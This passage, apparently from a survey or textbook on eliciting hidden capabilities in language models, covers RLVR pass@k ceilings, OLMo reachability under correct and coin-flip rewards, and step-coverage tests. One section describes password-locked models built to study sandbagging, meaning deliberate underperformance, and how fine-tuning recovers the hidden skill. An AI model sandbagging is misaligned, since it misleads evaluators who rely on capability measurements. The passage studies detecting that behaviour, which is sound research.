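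Differences in scoring explain some of the remaining disagreement. On the AIME, Wen and colleagues and Yue and colleagues obtained similar curves from final answers, and the models' order reversed only when the reasoning also had to be valid. Li and colleagues did not check the reasoning behind correct answers, so the base model may have guessed the answers to some of the 40 questions that the DAPO model could no longer solve. Lucky guesses are a weaker explanation for Yue and colleagues' programming results, where RLVR also narrowed the range of problems solved.

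Narrowing therefore seems to be a common effect of RLVR on problems that the base model sometimes solves. Extension is possible on harder problems if the training includes some that the model occasionally gets right. None of the models in these comparisons had more than 35 billion parameters, and the best-controlled experiment used models hundreds of times smaller than that.

### A lower bound used as a ceiling

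A base model's pass@256 is a lower bound on what the model can do with more attempts or a better prompt. It is a ceiling for reinforcement learning only if training cannot make the model solve a problem it failed 256 times. The definition of pass@k does not establish this, and neither does a crossing between the base and trained models' pass@k curves.

RLVR's sampling budget may explain why the score can look like a ceiling anyway. Yue and colleagues' run took 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem, or about 230 answers for each of the 2,000 training problems. If the base model doesn't find a solution in 256 attempts, the training run was also unlikely to find it on that problem. A run with ten times as many answers could reward successes that are ten times rarer. Training on one problem can also improve steps that the model then uses on another, as in the experiment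 with longer word problems.

Base-model scores can still help predict the result of training. Across Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints, those with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it. But a forecast based on these scores can be too low, and the scores are not a ceiling because trained models sometimes exceed them. RLVR can also make a model lose solutions it could find before, so an evaluator can get the highest lower bound by sampling both the base model and the trained model and keeping the better result for each task.

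## Skills that training finds and prompting misses

A base model can score close to zero on a task and still do well after a few hundred training steps. The low score has three possible explanations. The model may already be able to do the task, but the prompts tried so far don't elicit it. It may be able to do each part of the task but not combine them. Or it may be unable to do some of the parts, so training has to teach them.

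### Models with a password

An elicitation method is easier to judge on a model whose hidden skill the evaluator already knows. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models, called password-locked models, from open models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each one to give strong answers when the prompt began and ended with the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, on most tasks the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Most of the prompts without the correct password contained a wrong one, so the model had to learn the exact sentence. The model's score with the password is the target that an elicitation method should reach without it.

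Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU. They report most results as curves, so the comparison between methods is approximate.

Few-shot prompting was used only on MMLU, where every prompt contained one correctly answered question. It did not unlock the model, partly because the model had been deliberately trained to answer badly after exactly this kind of prompt.

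Supervised fine-tuning worked far better than prompting. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden skill, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a written solution. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password.

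The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With demonstrations generated by Llama 7B, the unlocked model scored higher than Llama 7B but lower than it did with the password, no matter how many demonstrations were used. An evaluator can therefore underestimate a hidden skill if the demonstrations are worse than what the model can do.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, but no demonstrations. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia, so it produced hardly any correct solutions to reward.

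Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their results are more informative about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, than about ordinary elicitation failures. The same training that hid the strong behaviour also taught the model to produce it after the password, so it was probably easier to bring back than a skill that a model has never had reason to display. Ordinary models may also produce no good answers for reinforcement learning to reward. In a toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it by fine-tuning.

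In either case, if mediocre demonstrations can't fully recover a skill this easy to elicit, there is little reason to expect them to recover a harder one.

### Two checkpoints with the same score

In an ordinary model, nobody knows the hidden skill beforehand, so an evaluator has to train the model and see how far it gets. Mao and colleagues did this with 37 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 25 from pretraining and 12 from midtraining. Their reachability, defined earlier, is the highest expected score that any allowed training procedure attains within a budget. Subtracting the checkpoint's current score $J(\theta_0)$ gives the gain still available:

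$$\Delta_{\text{reach}}(\theta_0) = \text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) - J(\theta_0)$$

Any one allowed procedure gives a lower bound on this gain.

The main task was arithmetic word problems generated from templates, with 800 problems for training and 200 for testing. Each run lasted 500 steps. At every step the model wrote four answers to one problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct ones. The table shows all four runs for the two checkpoints that started at 3.5%.

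| Tokens of pretraining | Before | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 55.0 | 33.5 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 31.1 |

The figures of 8.5% and 55% come from the best runs. Reachability is defined by the expected score, so the means are better estimates, and they still differ by 26 points. The later checkpoint ended higher in all four pairs of runs with the same seed, but the smallest p-value the test can give with so few pairs is 0.125, so this comparison is only suggestive by itself. The results for later checkpoints make it more convincing, since all four runs finished above 60% by the end of pretraining.

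The gap also depends on the task. In a second test, the model read facts about invented people and cities and answered questions such as where someone's teacher lives. The 462-billion-token checkpoint scored 3.0%, about the same as on arithmetic, yet both training runs reached at least 97%. Choosing one of the four cities at random would score 25%, so the 3.0% suggests that the model often gave no readable answer. The two starting scores did not indicate that this skill would be easy to train and arithmetic would not.

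### Three stages of training response

Mao and colleagues also trained every checkpoint with random rewards, in which a coin flip decides whether an answer counts as good. Comparing the two kinds of reward, they distinguish three stages, which they name dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). One checkpoint from each stage shows the pattern:

| Stage | Checkpoint | Before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
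|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Receptive | end of pretraining, 3,896 billion | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into midtraining | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 |

None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, compared with 15 of the 96 from midtraining, the last stage. But results from midtraining were unstable, with the mean gain from random rewards exceeding 10 points at only three of the twelve checkpoints and falling below zero at some.

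OLMo 3 went through the stages in the same order, while the smaller SmolLM2 only became receptive. In programming, two midtraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 solved none of the test problems before training. After training with correct rewards, their best runs solved 22% and 27%.

The jump at the start of midtraining may have an ordinary cause. OLMo 2's midtraining data included GSM8K's own training set and other problems in the same style. A model recently trained on school word problems may need only a small push to solve similar ones, and a lucky series of coin flips could provide it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to the task changes between their checkpoints.

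### Rewards decided by a coin

Correct rewards tell the model which of its answers are right, so some of the final score may come from what training taught. A run of 500 steps with four yes-or-no rewards each can pass on up to 2,000 bits about the answers, roughly ten times what the 13-parameter update described earlier can hold. Random rewards pass on none. If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ whether the answer is correct, $H_t$ the training so far and $X_t$ the problem, then the mutual information between reward and correctness is zero:

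$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

Mao and colleagues prove a stronger result about the whole run, that nothing in a model trained on coin-flip rewards can have come from the answer key. Suppose two runs have the same problems, sampling randomness and coin flips, but different answer keys, one of them full of errors. The first answers are identical because the model is never given the key. The coins then assign identical rewards, which produce identical updates, so the next answers are identical too. The same holds at every later step, so both runs end with the same model.

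Training on coin flips can help because a single run drifts. For a fixed group of answers, reversing every flip reverses the raw update, so the updates cancel on average, but they need not cancel within one run. The directions in which a run can drift depend on what the model tends to write. If a small change in the weights would make the model much better at arithmetic, a few runs may produce that change by chance.

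Two experiments support this account. In the first, Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first midtraining checkpoint on the same stored answers with the same coin flips. When both trained on answers written by the pretraining checkpoint, the midtraining checkpoint reached 80.0% in its best run, while the pretraining checkpoint never finished above 9.5%. The difference must therefore come from the model being trained. Only one of six planned statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, the midtraining checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, than the pretraining checkpoint's when both learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers.

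The second experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from about 20% to 68.5%, but many runs got worse, so the mean fell to 17.5%. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

Gains from training with random rewards are limited evidence of what a base model could already do. An evaluator who keeps the best of eight runs uses the answer key to choose it. That choice conveys at most three bits of information, but even one bit can be enough to distinguish an excellent model from a useless one. Mao and colleagues had also used labelled results from 1,224 exploratory runs to choose their training settings. A model can also learn from the instruction and from its own answers, so a gain under random rewards does not prove that it had the complete skill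 from the start.

Some of the change in these runs was in the form of the answers. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or more fell below 50% when the extractor counted only answers given on the requested answer line, and one dropped from 89.5% to zero. The more lenient extractor still required the right number, so the gain is not meaningless, but it may partly resemble the gain from rewarding format alone.

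### How the starting scores were obtained

The two scores of 3.5% come from a weak procedure. Each checkpoint wrote one greedy answer per problem, with no worked examples in the prompt and a limit of 96 tokens. If the extractor found no marked answer, equation or answer phrase, it took the last number in the output, even if that number came from a new problem the model had gone on to invent.

To check how much this matters, Mao and colleagues ignored everything after a new "Question:" line. The last pretraining checkpoint's score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, while the first midtraining checkpoint's rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%, so the pretraining checkpoint now scored higher. About half of the 79.5-point gain in the table above could therefore be skill the model had already shown but the extractor missed. A similar rule raised an OLMo 3 checkpoint's score from 15.5% to 53%.

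The paper does not report rescored figures for the checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens. Three worked examples, or a hundred samples per problem, might have shown that the later checkpoint could already solve more problems. The two checkpoints therefore show that equal scores under one poor procedure can hide very different potential, but they don't show that good prompting would have missed the difference.

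The midtraining result holds up better. In the experiment with stored answers, the midtraining checkpoint's average under the new rule rose from 14.5% to more than 38% with either set of answers. The pretraining checkpoint's average fell from 41.5% to below 30%, although it had improved slightly under the original extractor.

### Single steps and whole solutions

A model that fails a fair test even with many samples may be unable to do the individual steps, or it may only be unable to combine them. The bakery problem requires a multiplication and then a subtraction. A model might do each reliably when asked but never do one after the other on its own.

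Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring the two abilities separately before any training. The first measurement is pass@K for the whole problem, at the largest K the evaluator can afford. For the second, the evaluator splits a correct solution into steps and tests each one alone, naming the operation and supplying any earlier result. If $q_j$ is the model's success rate on step $j$, its coverage of the steps is the rate on the weakest one:

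$$c = \min_j q_j$$

When pass@K and coverage are both high, reinforcement learning can make existing solutions more frequent. The dispute over large-k scores centres on this case. If coverage is high but pass@K is low, the model has difficulty combining the steps. When both are low, the model probably has to learn at least one step first. A high pass@K with low coverage suggests that the list of steps is wrong or that the model has memorised the answers.

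Qu tested the idea on strings of five digits with two operations. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 54321 becomes 43215. Operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 54321 becomes 84321. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) different amounts of supervised practice, then the same reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each cell shows pass@64 before reinforcement learning and pass@1 after it, in percent.

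| Supervised practice | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed problems | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed problems | 3.3 → 17.2 | 2.0 → 23.4 | 9.3 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed problems | 18.0 → 45.2 | 63.3 → 97.9 | 7.3 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed problems | 89.3 → 98.8 | 98.7 → 98.9 | 53.3 → 86.8 |

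After separate practice, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly, yet none solved any of 150 mixed problems, even with 64 tries at each. Reinforcement learning left two of them at zero because there were no complete solutions to reward, even though the models could do each step. A hundred mixed examples were enough to get them to produce complete solutions.

Gemma is the exception. According to its training logs, before reinforcement learning it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, a success rate of roughly one in 20,000. A rate that low is consistent with the 9,600 failed attempts on the test problems. The few lucky successes on the training problems were apparently enough to start the learning.

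The step test also gave a wrong result for models that practised F and then 300 mixed problems. They almost always failed at G by itself, which suggested that they had yet to learn it, but they used G correctly within some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning improved them. Qu concedes that the experiments do not yet show that step scores predict anything that pass@K doesn't. The test will be harder to apply to real mathematics or programming, where a problem can have many valid solutions with different steps.

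### Predicting skills before prompts show them

Fine-tuning can also indicate when a skill will become visible to prompting in later models. On some tests, few-shot accuracy stays near chance as pretraining loss falls, then begins to rise at a certain point. If $\ell$ is the pretraining loss, $\ell^*$ the loss at which the rise begins, $r$ the chance level and $\alpha$ the slope, accuracy is roughly

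$$A = r + \alpha \max(0,\ \ell^* - \ell)$$

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU follows a curve of the same shape for fine-tuned models as for few-shot prompted ones, but starts to rise at a higher pretraining loss, and so in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, the rise started at an even higher loss. The shift was consistent across model sizes at equal pretraining loss.

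The size of the shift can therefore help predict the loss at which few-shot scores begin to rise, before any model reaches it. Suppose scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.6 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.4 after 1,000 and 2.2 after 100. Extending the pattern to ten examples, about as many as a few-shot prompt holds, gives a loss near 2.0. If the current model has a loss of 2.1, its few-shot score is still at chance, but a slightly better model should begin to succeed.

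From 839 billion tokens to the end of pretraining, the OLMo checkpoints' single-answer scores stayed between 1% and 9%, while their best scores after further training rose from 55% to about 90%. Forecasting from this trend assumes that later models learn from similar data. Adding instruction data to pretraining could make the prompted skill appear earlier without changing the trend, since newer base models are more familiar with the tests.

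### Telling the cases apart

Several measurements together can separate the three possibilities better than any one of them:

| Measurement | Present but not shown | Can be assembled from parts | Must be learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and many samples | usually some complete solutions | few or none | none, apart from guesses |
| Each step tested alone | success | success | failure on at least one step |
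| First steps of a solution supplied | model often finishes it | model finishes it far more often than it solves the whole problem | model still fails at the missing step |
| Light training | a few good demonstrations are enough | a few combined examples, or rare successes to reward | little gain until training teaches the missing step |

Qu also proposes measuring how well the model finishes a solution when the first steps are supplied. For the bakery problem, the evaluator would put "7 × 12 = 84" into the answer and count how often the model goes on to reach 54. If the model solves the whole problem 5% of the time but reaches 54 in 90% of attempts that start with this step, subtraction is not what holds it back.

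Prompting and sampling alone can't establish that a model lacks a skill. Password-locked models have the full skill, yet prompts without the password may never reveal it, while training on one good demonstration often does. In early OLMo checkpoints, by contrast, 500 training steps with correct rewards barely improved arithmetic. This is evidence only that the skill was out of reach of those 500 steps, because the models rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Supplying the intermediate results, or training on a few worked solutions, would better test whether the models could do the individual steps of the arithmetic.
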